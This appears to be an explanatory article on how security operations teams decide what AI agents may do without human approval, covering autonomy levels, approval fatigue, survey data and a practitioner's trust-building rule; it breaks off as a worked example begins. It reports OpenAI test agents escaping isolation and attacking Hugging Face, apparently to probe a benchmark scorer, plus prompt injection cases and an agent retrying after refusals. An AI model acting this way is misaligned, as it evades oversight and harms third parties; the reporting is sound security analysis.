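# How security operations teams decide what AI agents may do without human approval

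## What a security operations centre decides, and what changes when an agent acts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds to them. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and government departments run their own SOCs or pay an outside firm to do the work. Most of the work is making many small decisions, such as whether an alert matters, what else to look up, whether to cut a machine off from the network and when to close the case. SOCs have long used scripted software for part of this work. Many now also use AI agents, programs built on a language model that choose their own next steps and can call tools, such as a log search or a command that isolates a laptop.

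Once an agent can call such a command, the SOC must decide whether it may do so without human approval, meaning a person's consent to that specific action before it takes effect. A single rule for the whole SOC makes little sense, because a team may let an agent look up an internet address without approval but refuse to let it disable the finance director's account. In practice, most teams let agents only recommend actions or act after approval. Vendors of these agents also produce much of the evidence about them, so it matters who measured a figure.

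### One alert, from detection to closure

In an invented but ordinary case, someone signs in to an accountant's email account at 14:05 with the correct password, from a country where her firm has no staff. The sign-in service logs this. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers such logs from across the organisation, converts them to a common format and runs rules over them, and one of the rules raises an alert. This step is called detection. Whoever wrote the rule, usually a senior analyst, decided what counts as suspicious enough to bother a person with, usually months earlier.

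A junior analyst picks up the alert and starts enrichment, which means collecting context. The analyst might check whether the accountant is travelling, whether attackers have used this internet address before, and whether the sign-in also passed a second check, such as a code on her phone. The analyst decides which of these lookups to make and when to stop, and the volume of alerts makes it tempting to stop early. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The share of alerts that are false alarms is much less certain, and the paper gives it as up to 80%, 90% and up to 99% in different passages.

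At 14:20 the accountant opens a document that the intruder has left in her shared folder, and an unknown program starts on her laptop. This time the alert comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each laptop and server that records what programs do and can cut the device off from the network. There are now two alerts in two systems, and deciding that they belong to one incident is called correlation. Extended detection and response (XDR) products do some of this automatically by combining device data with data from other sources, such as email and cloud services. Without an XDR product, the link depends on an analyst remembering that the same name appeared on both alerts.

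The analysts then reach a verdict on whether this is an attack. The sign-in alone might have been a holiday. An unknown program 15 minutes later is harder to explain innocently, though an IT contractor working remotely on her machine could leave similar traces. The junior analyst triages the alerts, sorting them into those to close, investigate or escalate. A more experienced analyst confirms the verdict and chooses the containment, the action that stops the attack from spreading.

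Containment here involves two decisions, whether to isolate the accountant's laptop and whether to disable her account. Isolating the laptop stops the malware from reaching other machines, but the intruder still has her password and can keep reading her email. Disabling the account stops the intruder from signing in with that password, but the malware keeps running on the laptop. It also locks her out of every service she signs in to, whereas isolating the laptop takes away one device.

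After the clean-up, somebody closes the case and records why. Analysts close most alerts much sooner. If the junior analyst had decided at 14:10 that the accountant was on holiday, the case would have ended there. An error like that is easy to miss because nobody calls the help desk about an attack that an analyst has filed as a false alarm, whereas a wrongly isolated laptop prompts a call within minutes.

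Mohsin and colleagues describe four tiers of SOC staff. Tier 1 analysts monitor, triage and escalate, while Tier 2 analysts investigate and contain. Tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and tunes the detection rules. Tier 4 is responsible for policy and for major decisions in a crisis such as a ransomware outbreak, in which malware locks an organisation's data until it pays. Tier 2 therefore has authority over the accountant's laptop. The decision to shut down the payroll server at the end of the month would be made at a higher tier or, in many firms, outside the SOC by whoever runs payroll.

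### Scripts and agents

Software was isolating machines without human approval well before language models arrived. SOAR platforms (security orchestration, automation and response) run playbooks, which are workflows with fixed steps and branches. A playbook for the laptop might isolate it, open a ticket and notify the user if EDR reports malware with high confidence and the device is not a server. The playbook's author chooses every step beforehand, so a reviewer can read it and know everything it can do. The SOC approves the playbook once and then lets it run. However, the playbook does not respond to an attack that does not meet its conditions, and Mohsin and colleagues list this failure to adapt to new attack patterns among the main limits of SOAR.

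An agent starts from a goal and a set of tools. Given the 14:05 sign-in, it might check the accountant's calendar, find no travel, search for other accounts with sign-ins from the same address, find one, and investigate that account before returning to hers. On the next alert of the same type, it may take different steps. Nobody can read all its possible runs in advance, so a SOC can't review an agent the way it reviews a playbook. The SOC can still set in advance which tools the agent may call, on which targets, and how often.

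Playbooks and agents also differ in how they handle text. Attackers write much of what a SOC reads, including email bodies, file names and the contents of some log fields. They can plant text there that an agent's model treats as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. A playbook that compares a field with a list is not vulnerable to this. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint security, reports that adversaries injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. That count covers generative AI tools in general, so it is only limited evidence of how often prompt injection works on SOC agents.

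Some designs combine an agent with a playbook. The agent decides that isolation is the right response and starts the playbook, which carries out the isolation the same way every time. This makes the action predictable even when the agent's reasoning is not. It doesn't settle whether the agent should have the authority to act, because the agent still chooses when to act and on what.

### Five levels, and why one number is too few

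Mohsin and colleagues grade a SOC's autonomy from 0 to 4, on a scale they adapted from the standard that grades self-driving cars. They assign each level a range of values for a score $A$, which runs from 0 (a person does everything) to 1 (the software does everything).

| Level | Score $A$ | Example from Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | about 0 | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses or isolate machines by hand |
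| 1, assisted | 0.2–0.4 | A SIEM scores alerts by severity and recommends actions; analysts review the serious ones and approve, for instance, a password reset |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | A SOAR platform starts isolation workflows when it detects malware, but waits for confirmation before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Agents remove phishing emails, block malicious addresses and isolate compromised devices; analysts review periodically and step in on uncertain or novel cases |
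| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | A platform hunts for threats, contains ransomware, begins recovery and updates its own detection models; analysts audit from time to time |

Other scales divide the same range into different levels, including the one in the Security Autonomy Matrix, a framework for recording an agent's authority. "Level 3" therefore means little without the name of the scale.

The score comes from a formula:

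$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

Here $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ its risk and $T$ the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two $\lambda$ are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how it has performed so far and how certain it is. It is sensible that autonomy falls with complexity and risk and rises with trust, but the arithmetic is less sensible. When $T = 1$, the second term vanishes and $A = 1$, however risky the task. With both weights at 0.5 and the riskiest, most complex task possible ($C = R = 1$), the formula reduces to $A = T$, so a trust score of 0.9 would put shutting down a hospital's records system at Level 4. The formula also has no term for whether the SOC can undo the action, except as part of a general "risk". It is useful for showing which factors affect autonomy, but it would be a poor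 way to calculate a grant, the recorded permission for an agent to act within limits.

The same researchers tested the scheme in a cyber range, a simulated network for exercises, which used 55 virtual machines to resemble a port. Their agent, CyberAlly, runs on a fine-tuned OpenAI model and worked mostly at Level 2, moving to Level 3 for low-risk tasks as analysts came to trust it. They report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and mean time to respond from eight hours to 90 minutes. These figures come from the agent's builders and describe a human team using it against attacks staged by a red team. They don't show how much of the improvement came from letting the agent act alone and how much from faster investigation. The researchers give no count of wrong containments, but mention that analysts reversed "unintended blocks".

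In the table's Level 2 example, the platform isolates ordinary machines on its own and requires approval only for critical servers and privileged accounts. It therefore operates at Level 3 for the accountant's laptop and Level 2 for the payroll server, so the level applies to each decision rather than to the whole platform. Mohsin and colleagues partly acknowledge this by scoring tasks separately, with 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking a known malicious address and 0.1 to 0.3 for investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

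The idea is much older than SOC agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far to automate each. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the accountant's case, enrichment is acquisition, correlation and the verdict are analysis, deciding between the laptop and the account is the choice of action, and the isolation command is execution. A SOC can fully automate acquisition and analysis, leave the choice to a person and automate execution, which is usually what a "human approval" setting does.

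Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. In the approval setting, the analyst who used to investigate the sign-in now reads the agent's summary of it. The analyst keeps the formal authority, but much of the judgement now happens earlier, during the agent's investigation. If the agent never looked at the second account, the analyst who approves the isolation will probably never hear of it.

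### Before, during or after

People in the field describe the human's position in relation to a loop. A human in the loop approves each action beforehand, so an agent that proposes isolating a laptop must wait for an analyst to agree. A human on the loop supervises as the agent acts, so the agent isolates the laptop at once while an analyst watches a feed of such actions and can override them. With the human out of the loop, oversight comes afterwards, when someone audits last week's isolations and perhaps tightens the rules. The terms are used loosely, and Mohsin and colleagues put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the title of Level 3 but describe its analysts as on the loop.

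If an analyst is at lunch and doesn't respond, an agent that needs approval cannot act, while a supervised agent goes ahead. Supervision therefore protects people only if someone looks at the feed soon enough and can still reverse what the agent did. That is easy to arrange when the agent has isolated a laptop, and much harder when it has wiped one. Audit comes too late to help an accountant whose laptop the agent isolated by mistake, but it can show that the agent has been isolating accountants' laptops every month-end.

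Mohsin and colleagues argue that requiring human approval for every action makes analysts a bottleneck, and that removing people from the loop lets misclassifications go unnoticed. They also warn that arrangements between these two risk automation bias, where analysts trust the software so much that they stop checking it.

### How fast intruders move

The case for letting an agent act alone rests mostly on speed. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. The average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, which the company calls a 65% increase in speed over 2024 and which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion from the same report in which data theft began within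 four minutes of first access. Counting from when the malware ran at 14:20, an intruder of average speed would reach a second machine by 14:49. An analyst who sees the request immediately can respond before then, but not one who sees it an hour later, and no analyst can respond within 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells products that respond automatically, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising how fast intruders move.

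In some break-ins, one criminal group gains access and hands it to another, which then does the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, found that the median time to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. The 22 seconds therefore measure how soon the second group has a way in, and ransomware may still be hours away. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. They affect triage more than containment, because busy analysts leave minor alerts until later and, as Mandiant points out, a "minor" alert can turn into a major compromise very quickly.

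Many intruders are in no hurry. In the same Mandiant data, the median time an intruder stayed undetected rose from 11 to 14 days, largely because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers who had taken jobs under false identities. Waiting ten minutes for approval makes little difference against these intruders, and the hard part is finding them.

In July 2026, a group of AI agents carried out an attack that illustrates the speed argument. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to exploit software flaws. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a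 company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR dates the start of the attack to Saturday 11 July and concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. The agent counts are estimates because METR's staff relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its processing machines. The attacker took over the server, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. A later timeline from the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, a longer period than METR gives for the attack. That averages between two and three actions a minute, day and night, for four and a half days. A person could match that pace for an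 hour, but a team working shifts would struggle to keep it up through a weekend.

On the defender's side, the case supports using AI to gather and analyse information, but it doesn't show that an agent can contain an attack alone. Hugging Face says that a language model sorted its security data and that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. It then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, where it would have expected days. The company credits its teams, who worked around the clock, with containing the attack by steps such as revoking credentials and rebuilding machines, and doesn't claim that an agent did any of this alone. One of its fixes was to make sure that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had been taking too long to reach people.

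Hugging Face also found that commercial AI providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A SOC that gives an agent authority to contain attacks has to know whether safeguards on the agent's model will block its requests during an attack.

Speed of response is arguably the wrong thing to focus on. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new but the attacker's moves as familiar. It recommends established remedies, such as giving each account only the access it needs and letting credentials expire quickly. These slow down any kind of attacker without requiring anyone to make a decision during the incident. Teams still need containment for intruders who get through.

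### What a wrong containment costs

False containment, in which a SOC contains a legitimate device or account, causes an outage in the SOC's own organisation. In one scenario from the port exercise, the attackers wanted to stop trains from unloading, and CyberAlly responded by isolating industrial controllers in the train system. That may well be the right response to a real attack, but if the alarm were false, isolating the controllers could cause the same stoppage the attackers wanted.

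A little arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Let $p$ be the probability that the device really is compromised, $L$ the extra damage an intruder would do while the agent waits for approval, and $D$ the cost of isolating a healthy device. If the approver would always decide correctly, acting at once is better when $pL > (1-p)D$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{D}{D + L}$$

Suppose isolating the accountant's laptop by mistake costs £200 in lost work, and waiting would let a real intruder do £10,000 of further damage. The agent should then act if the probability of a real intrusion is above about 2%. If mistakenly isolating a payroll server costs £40,000 and waiting would still allow £10,000 of damage, the threshold is 80%. These made-up figures show why a SOC might allow the first action and forbid the second on identical evidence. Quick rollback, the undoing of an action, lowers the threshold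 by reducing $D$, while an analyst who answers within a minute raises it by reducing $L$.

The 2% threshold is worrying, though, because an agent could isolate 49 healthy laptops for every compromised one and the calculation would still justify it. The calculation treats each laptop separately, but isolating 49 in one afternoon could stop a whole department from working. Unlike an analyst who misreads a single alert, an agent that misreads a type of alert can repeat the mistake on every machine that raises it before anyone notices the first error.

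The formula also assumed that the approver catches every error. An analyst who accepts whatever the agent proposes adds the delay without preventing any of the outages.

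## What security teams say they let AI do, and what human approval is worth

In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the survey that asked about this most directly, 70% of respondents said their SOC lets AI act only after a person approves. Another 14% let AI take some actions on its own, 13% let it recommend but not act, 2% gave it no role in decisions, and 1% weren't sure. Darktrace sells software that responds to attacks automatically, so it would benefit if more SOCs let AI act without approval.

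### What the 14% counts

AimPoint Group ran the survey online for Darktrace in October and November 2025. The 1,540 respondents came from 14 countries, and most of them were executives, managers or team leads. The published shares by role add up to 112%, presumably because some people chose more than one role.

In the chart, headed "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today", the 14% are respondents who chose "High: AI can act independently, including taking some remediation actions". "Medium" meant that AI could act with human approval, and "low" that it only recommended. A SOC that lets software isolate ordinary laptops but requires approval for servers strictly belongs under "high", though a manager thinking mainly of the servers might well choose "medium". The 14% is the share of respondents who report any independent action, and the share of actions that AI takes alone may be far smaller.

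"AI" also covers several technologies here. Two-thirds of the respondents said their security tools included agentic AI, and the same share reported supervised machine learning, which vendors have used to detect malware for over a decade. Some of the 14% may be describing an old malware classifier that quarantines files.

In an article about the results, Darktrace says that 86% of respondents don't allow AI to take even small remediation actions without human oversight. That figure includes everyone outside the 14%, even people who weren't sure, and the published answers don't distinguish between small and large actions.

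Threat analysts reported less automation than chief information security officers (CISOs) did. Among CISOs, 18% chose "high", against 15% of IT managers and 9% of both security architects and threat analysts. The gap was wider further down the scale, where 27% of threat analysts but only 5% of CISOs said that AI only makes recommendations. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their organisations are. That may be right, but the CISOs and analysts didn't necessarily work for the same employers, and operators, analysts and incident responders together made up only 8% of the sample, about 120 people.

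Most respondents (74%) said they were limiting AI's autonomy in the SOC until explainability improved, yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63% agreed with both statements. Perhaps they can read the AI's explanation but can't tell whether it is true. Survey respondents also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the 74% is weak evidence that better explanations would lead SOCs to give AI more authority.

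### Using AI, trusting it and letting it act

Other surveys from 2026 report figures that look comparable with Darktrace's. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 41% of organisations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% use it informally with no policy. In Torq's *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026), 97% of security leaders were confident that AI could handle triage, and 35% used it for triage. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, Kohgadai (2026) asked which actions SOCs let AI carry out, and the answers suggest much more autonomy than Darktrace found.

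| Survey | Who paid, and what they sell | Who answered | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | Darktrace: automatic threat response | 1,540 security staff, mostly leaders | How independently AI may act in their SOC |
| Crowley | SANS Institute: security training; sponsor Horizon3.ai: automated penetration testing | 444 practitioners, plus 69 executives in a separate survey | "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" |
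| Bromiley | SANS Institute; sponsor Backslash Security: application security | 536 practitioners whose organisations use AI or plan to | Whether a policy covers their use of generative AI for security tasks |
| Torq | Torq: SOC automation | More than 450 CISOs and SOC leaders in four countries, through Sapio Research | Whether they are confident in AI for a task, and whether they use it for that task |
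| Kohgadai | Prophet Security: AI that investigates alerts | 250 security leaders and practitioners, through the survey firm ViB | Which actions AI may execute |

Bromiley also works for Prophet Security, so people with a commercial interest in SOC automation helped produce most of these numbers. The bigger obstacle to combining them is that some measure whether teams use AI, some whether they trust it, and others whether they let it act.

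Reported use of AI in the SOC ranges from 40% of Kohgadai's respondents, who run it today, to 94% of Torq's, who use it "in some capacity". Crowley's 79% combines the 36% who answered yes with the 43% who use the tools outside any defined workflow; the rest either prohibit them or weren't sure. None of these figures measure what authority the AI has. A SOC with a well-documented AI tool that only summarises alerts would count among Crowley's 36%. Bromiley's 41% doesn't measure authority either, because a strict policy could forbid every action or permit dozens.

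How much security teams say they trust AI depends heavily on the human role described in the question. Bromiley asked about confidence in AI decisions made without human interaction, and only 37% of respondents chose alert triage, compared with 97% in Torq's survey. The two surveys sampled different people, but a leader could consistently give both answers by trusting AI to sort alerts only if an analyst checks the results. Only 30% of Bromiley's respondents trusted AI alone to confirm that a threat was real, the judgement that containment depends on.

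Torq interprets this to mean that teams believe AI can do the work but don't let it. For containment, 92% are confident in AI and 37% use it, similar to the figures for triage. But "using" AI for containment could mean only letting it suggest which laptop to isolate. In the same survey, 72% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI on incidents of medium severity and below, and only 3% wanted human approval for everything. These figures are consistent with Darktrace's 70%, because what a leader would be comfortable with may differ a lot from how the SOC has set up its software.

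The question in the Kohgadai survey is the closest to Darktrace's. In that survey, 44% let AI recommend actions that a person then executes, 30% let it execute low-risk actions automatically, 13% also let it execute medium-risk actions, and 13% restrict it to read-only triage. No respondents gave AI full autonomy. In total, 43% let AI execute some actions on its own, three times Darktrace's figure.

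Most of the difference may come from which respondents each survey counted. Kohgadai's percentages seem to cover only the roughly 100 respondents who already use AI, so the 43% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. As a share of all 250 respondents, it would be about 17%, close to Darktrace's 14%. That similarity may be a coincidence, because nearly everyone in Darktrace's sample gave AI some role. Kohgadai's published answers also include no option for AI that acts after someone clicks "approve", so Darktrace's largest group would have had to choose a different answer.

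Whichever figure is nearer the truth, both surveys found that most SOCs keep a person between the AI's conclusion and the action.

### The case for asking first

An organisation needs someone to answer for an outage. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) describes accountability for AI mistakes as a question now reaching boards. Rapid7, which sells managed detection and response, paid for the survey behind the report. According to Omdia's *AI in the SOC* (2026), the survey questioned 500 security professionals in February and March 2026. ISACA's *RSA 2026*, an account of a security conference, describes an emerging model in which agents must stop before any high-risk operation and get a person's cryptographic sign-off. The sign-off records who agreed to what, but if the request gave the analyst too little information to judge it, the record identifies someone to blame who had no real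 control.

People may also know things about the business that the agent doesn't. ISG's *Black Hat USA* warns that AI can recommend changes without understanding operational dependencies, and advises treating AI-written fixes as operational changes, with testing, approval and a rollback plan. The same applies to containment, where an agent may see that a server is behaving oddly but not know that payroll runs on it tonight. A night-shift analyst at an outside firm may not know either, so this is a stronger reason to ask whoever runs payroll than to ask whoever is on shift.

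Some actions also can't be undone, such as wiping a disk that has no backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide what agents may do, proposes stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Checking beforehand matters more if stopping the agent afterwards would be slow. In an ISACA poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident.

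About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. These errors are the best practical argument for human approval, provided the approver notices them. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions in particular, a much narrower demand than approval of every action.

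### An approval queue in minutes

Darktrace argues that waiting for human confirmation delays the response, adds to analysts' mental load and leaves gaps when the team is overwhelmed or unavailable. Whether a SOC can practically require human approval depends on how many requests arrive and how long it takes to check each one properly.

The median organisation in Kohgadai's survey receives about 100 alerts a day, but the largest organisations raise the mean to close to 1,000. Suppose alerts arrive evenly over three eight-hour shifts, an agent requests approval to act on 30% of them (an invented figure), and one analyst per shift answers the requests. That analyst would get 10 requests per shift at the median organisation and 100 at an organisation with 1,000 alerts a day.

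*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports how long volunteers took to decide whether to approve an AI agent's actions. The median decision took 16.3 seconds when volunteers saw a short description of the action and 38.6 seconds when they saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps. An analyst may need five minutes to open the device's records and check the agent's main claim, though that figure is a guess. The median full investigation takes about 45 minutes, according to Kohgadai.

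| Kind of check | Time per request | Minutes per shift, 10 requests | Minutes per shift, 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a short prompt | 16.3 seconds | 3 | 27 |
| Read the agent's full log | 38.6 seconds | 6 | 64 |
| Check the main claim | 5 minutes | 50 | 500 |
| Investigate again from the start | 45 minutes | 450 | 4,500 |

Torq reports that analysts spend 8.6 hours a week overseeing AI outputs, or about 103 minutes a day over a five-day week. At the median organisation, five-minute checks fit easily into that time. At the larger organisation, they would take more than an entire 480-minute shift, and 103 minutes would allow only about one minute per request. The complaint about volume is therefore persuasive for large SOCs but much less so for ordinary ones.

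Delay is a problem even for small SOCs, because attacks can trigger many alerts at once. If an intrusion at the median organisation produces 12 requests at the same time, the analyst opens the last one after 55 minutes. CrowdStrike reports that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, and by then the analyst has answered five requests. Putting the most urgent requests first would help, but the agent will often be the one ranking them. At night there may be nobody to ask. In Kohgadai's survey, the median time before an analyst picks up an alert is 23 minutes. If approval requests wait as long, little of the 29 minutes is left when someone reads them.

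### Do approvers catch bad requests?

People who answer similar prompts all day may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two systems, one sending a reviewer five requests a day and the other 500. By the 300th routine approval, the second reviewer is likely to keep clicking and miss a malicious request later in the queue. On this view, attention is limited, and each needless question uses up some of what the reviewer will need for a dangerous request. ASIS International, a body for security professionals, makes the related argument that automation bias makes approval ineffective in aerospace and defence. It would rather have people audit the agent's rules than its individual actions.

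*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do. A SOC approval prompt that shows only "run playbook 7" also gives the analyst too little information.

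Fatigue also makes approval records hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to keep moving, so a 98% approval rate doesn't necessarily show that a SOC's agent deserves more authority. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then tried another route.

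Hossain and colleagues tested how well people spot agent requests that break the user's instructions. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, 12 requests each from an office agent, half of which broke those instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A prompt injection in a supplier's note then led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so only someone who knew how the agent had built the file could see the violation. An analyst asked to approve isolating a laptop could face the same difficulty if the agent had earlier matched the alert to the wrong user.

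Volunteers shown only a short prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the safe ones. Showing the exact details of the action lowered unsafe approvals to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log lowered them to 32.5%. The researchers' own design, which states the combined effect of the agent's steps in one sentence, lowered them to 24.2% and was slightly quicker to use than the log. Its advantage over the log could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence that giving people more information than a short prompt reduces unsafe approvals looks stronger, but people given more information were also slightly more likely to refuse safe requests.

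These rates would make approval a rather poor filter in a SOC. If five of 100 proposed containments were wrong, an approver with the short prompt would stop about two of them. The approver would also refuse about eight of the 95 correct ones, and each of those refusals could leave an intruder active.

They also change the earlier calculation of when an agent should act at once, which assumed a perfect approver. As before, $p$ is the probability that the device is compromised, $D$ the cost of isolating a healthy device and $L$ the extra damage done while the agent waits. If the approver lets through a share $u$ of wrong containments, asking prevents only $1-u$ of the outages, and acting at once is better when

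$$p > \frac{(1-u)D}{(1-u)D + L}$$

For the payroll server, with $D$ at £40,000 and $L$ at £10,000, the threshold was 80% with a perfect approver. It falls to about 64% with $u = 0.55$, and to about 73% with the full log's $u = 0.325$. It would fall further if the calculation also counted correct containments that the approver refuses. A careless approver therefore strengthens the case for letting the agent act alone, though a SOC could also respond by improving the prompt.

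*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a similar failure rate with a different task. The study compared three ways for people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions. When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% of the overreaching actions got through.

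The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting something. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the overreaching actions ran. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. This is some evidence against the fatigue explanation, which predicts that people who see fewer requests will judge them better. It doesn't refute that explanation, because the groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and 18 prompts is a light load for a SOC. Still, halving a SOC's queue may not make its approvers careful.

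No equivalent figures have turned up for how often SOC analysts approve agents' requests or how many bad ones they catch. Analysts know far more about attacks than these volunteers did, which should help them. But bad requests are probably much rarer in a SOC than in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where they made up half the total, and a whole shift of sensible requests may dull attention in a way that 12 decisions in 20 minutes can't show. It is also unclear what counts as a bad request. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who judged whether 125 agent actions were risky agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

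A SOC could measure how often its own analysts approve bad requests by adding a few plainly wrong ones to the queue each week, with the actions disabled, and counting how many get approved. Many firms already test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails.

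## A practitioner's rule: extend trust one decision class at a time

Testing the approvers shows a SOC how well its approval step works, but before dropping that step for some decisions, the SOC also needs evidence about the agent. Tammy Hawkins, a security executive who has worked at MasterCard, Activision Blizzard and Intuit, argues that teams should gather this evidence themselves and widen an agent's authority gradually. She argued this in Mitiga's *Autonomy Is Earned, Not Installed* (2026) and later extended the argument in Mitiga's *I've Been Letting Machines Make Security Decisions for 15 Years* (2026).

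According to Mitiga's profile of Hawkins, she advises the company, which sells detection and response for cloud services and user accounts. The posts give her professional judgement and contain no measurements of SOC agents. One piece of her advice, to unify an organisation's security data before automating anything, closely matches what Mitiga sells. The rest doesn't depend on buying any particular product.

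Her rule is that an agent earns trust "one decision class at a time". She doesn't define a decision class, but a workable definition is a set of decisions similar enough in trigger, action, target and consequences of error that a team can grant authority over all of them together. Disabling an ordinary employee's account after a suspected password theft is about the right size for a class, whereas "responding to identity threats" is too broad.

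### Recommending and acting

Hawkins splits an agent's job into detection, enrichment, correlation, recommendation and action, and a team decides separately whether to trust the agent with each. The team might let an agent enrich alerts on its own long before letting it disable anything. She writes that agents at Intuit proved useful fastest in the middle of this sequence, where they took over repetitive work and left the final decision to people.

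A team can stop an agent's authority at any stage, but errors carry over from one stage to the next. If an agent is right 95% of the time at each of the first four stages, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time. The team therefore has to check the final recommendations as well as each stage.

The big step is letting an agent act instead of only recommend. Hawkins says a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of review, while a bad action might revoke someone's credential as a sale is closing or quarantine a production system. After a mistake like that, the security team loses the trust of the rest of the business.

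This comparison assumes that the reviewer notices the mistake. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who were shown only a short prompt approved 55% of bad requests. If analysts did the same, a wrong recommendation would on average do more than half as much damage as a wrong automatic action.

Waiting for human approval can also give an attack time to spread. Darktrace describes an intrusion into a customer's Office 365 accounts during which its response software took no action because it was waiting for human confirmation. The intruder sent phishing emails from the first account and took over two more. Darktrace thinks disabling the first account would probably have prevented this, which is plausible, though the story also helps Darktrace sell automatic response.

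### What Hawkins wants in place first

Hawkins would treat an agent like a new analyst on probation. The team gives it limited work, reviews the results and expands its authority as it shows good judgement. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), an opinion piece that promotes the SOC vendor Exaforce, describes teams doing much the same, one category of alert at a time.

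She also wants the team to log every decision so it can reconstruct what happened. If an agent disabled an account, the team would keep the original alert, each lookup and its result, the command and the time. The agent's written explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

Hawkins thinks most teams skip the rollback condition. Before an agent may act, the team must have tested a fast way to undo the action and must know whom to page when the agent is wrong. If the team is vague on either point, the agent should only recommend actions. This is also the easiest of her conditions to check. A team can disable a test account on a Sunday night, page the named person and time how long it takes to restore the account.

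Because an agent can repeat one mistake thousands of times in a minute, Hawkins also calls for circuit breakers, which halt an agent automatically when its behaviour becomes abnormal.

### Disabling an account, stage by stage

Suppose the agent is handling the suspicious sign-in to the accountant's email.

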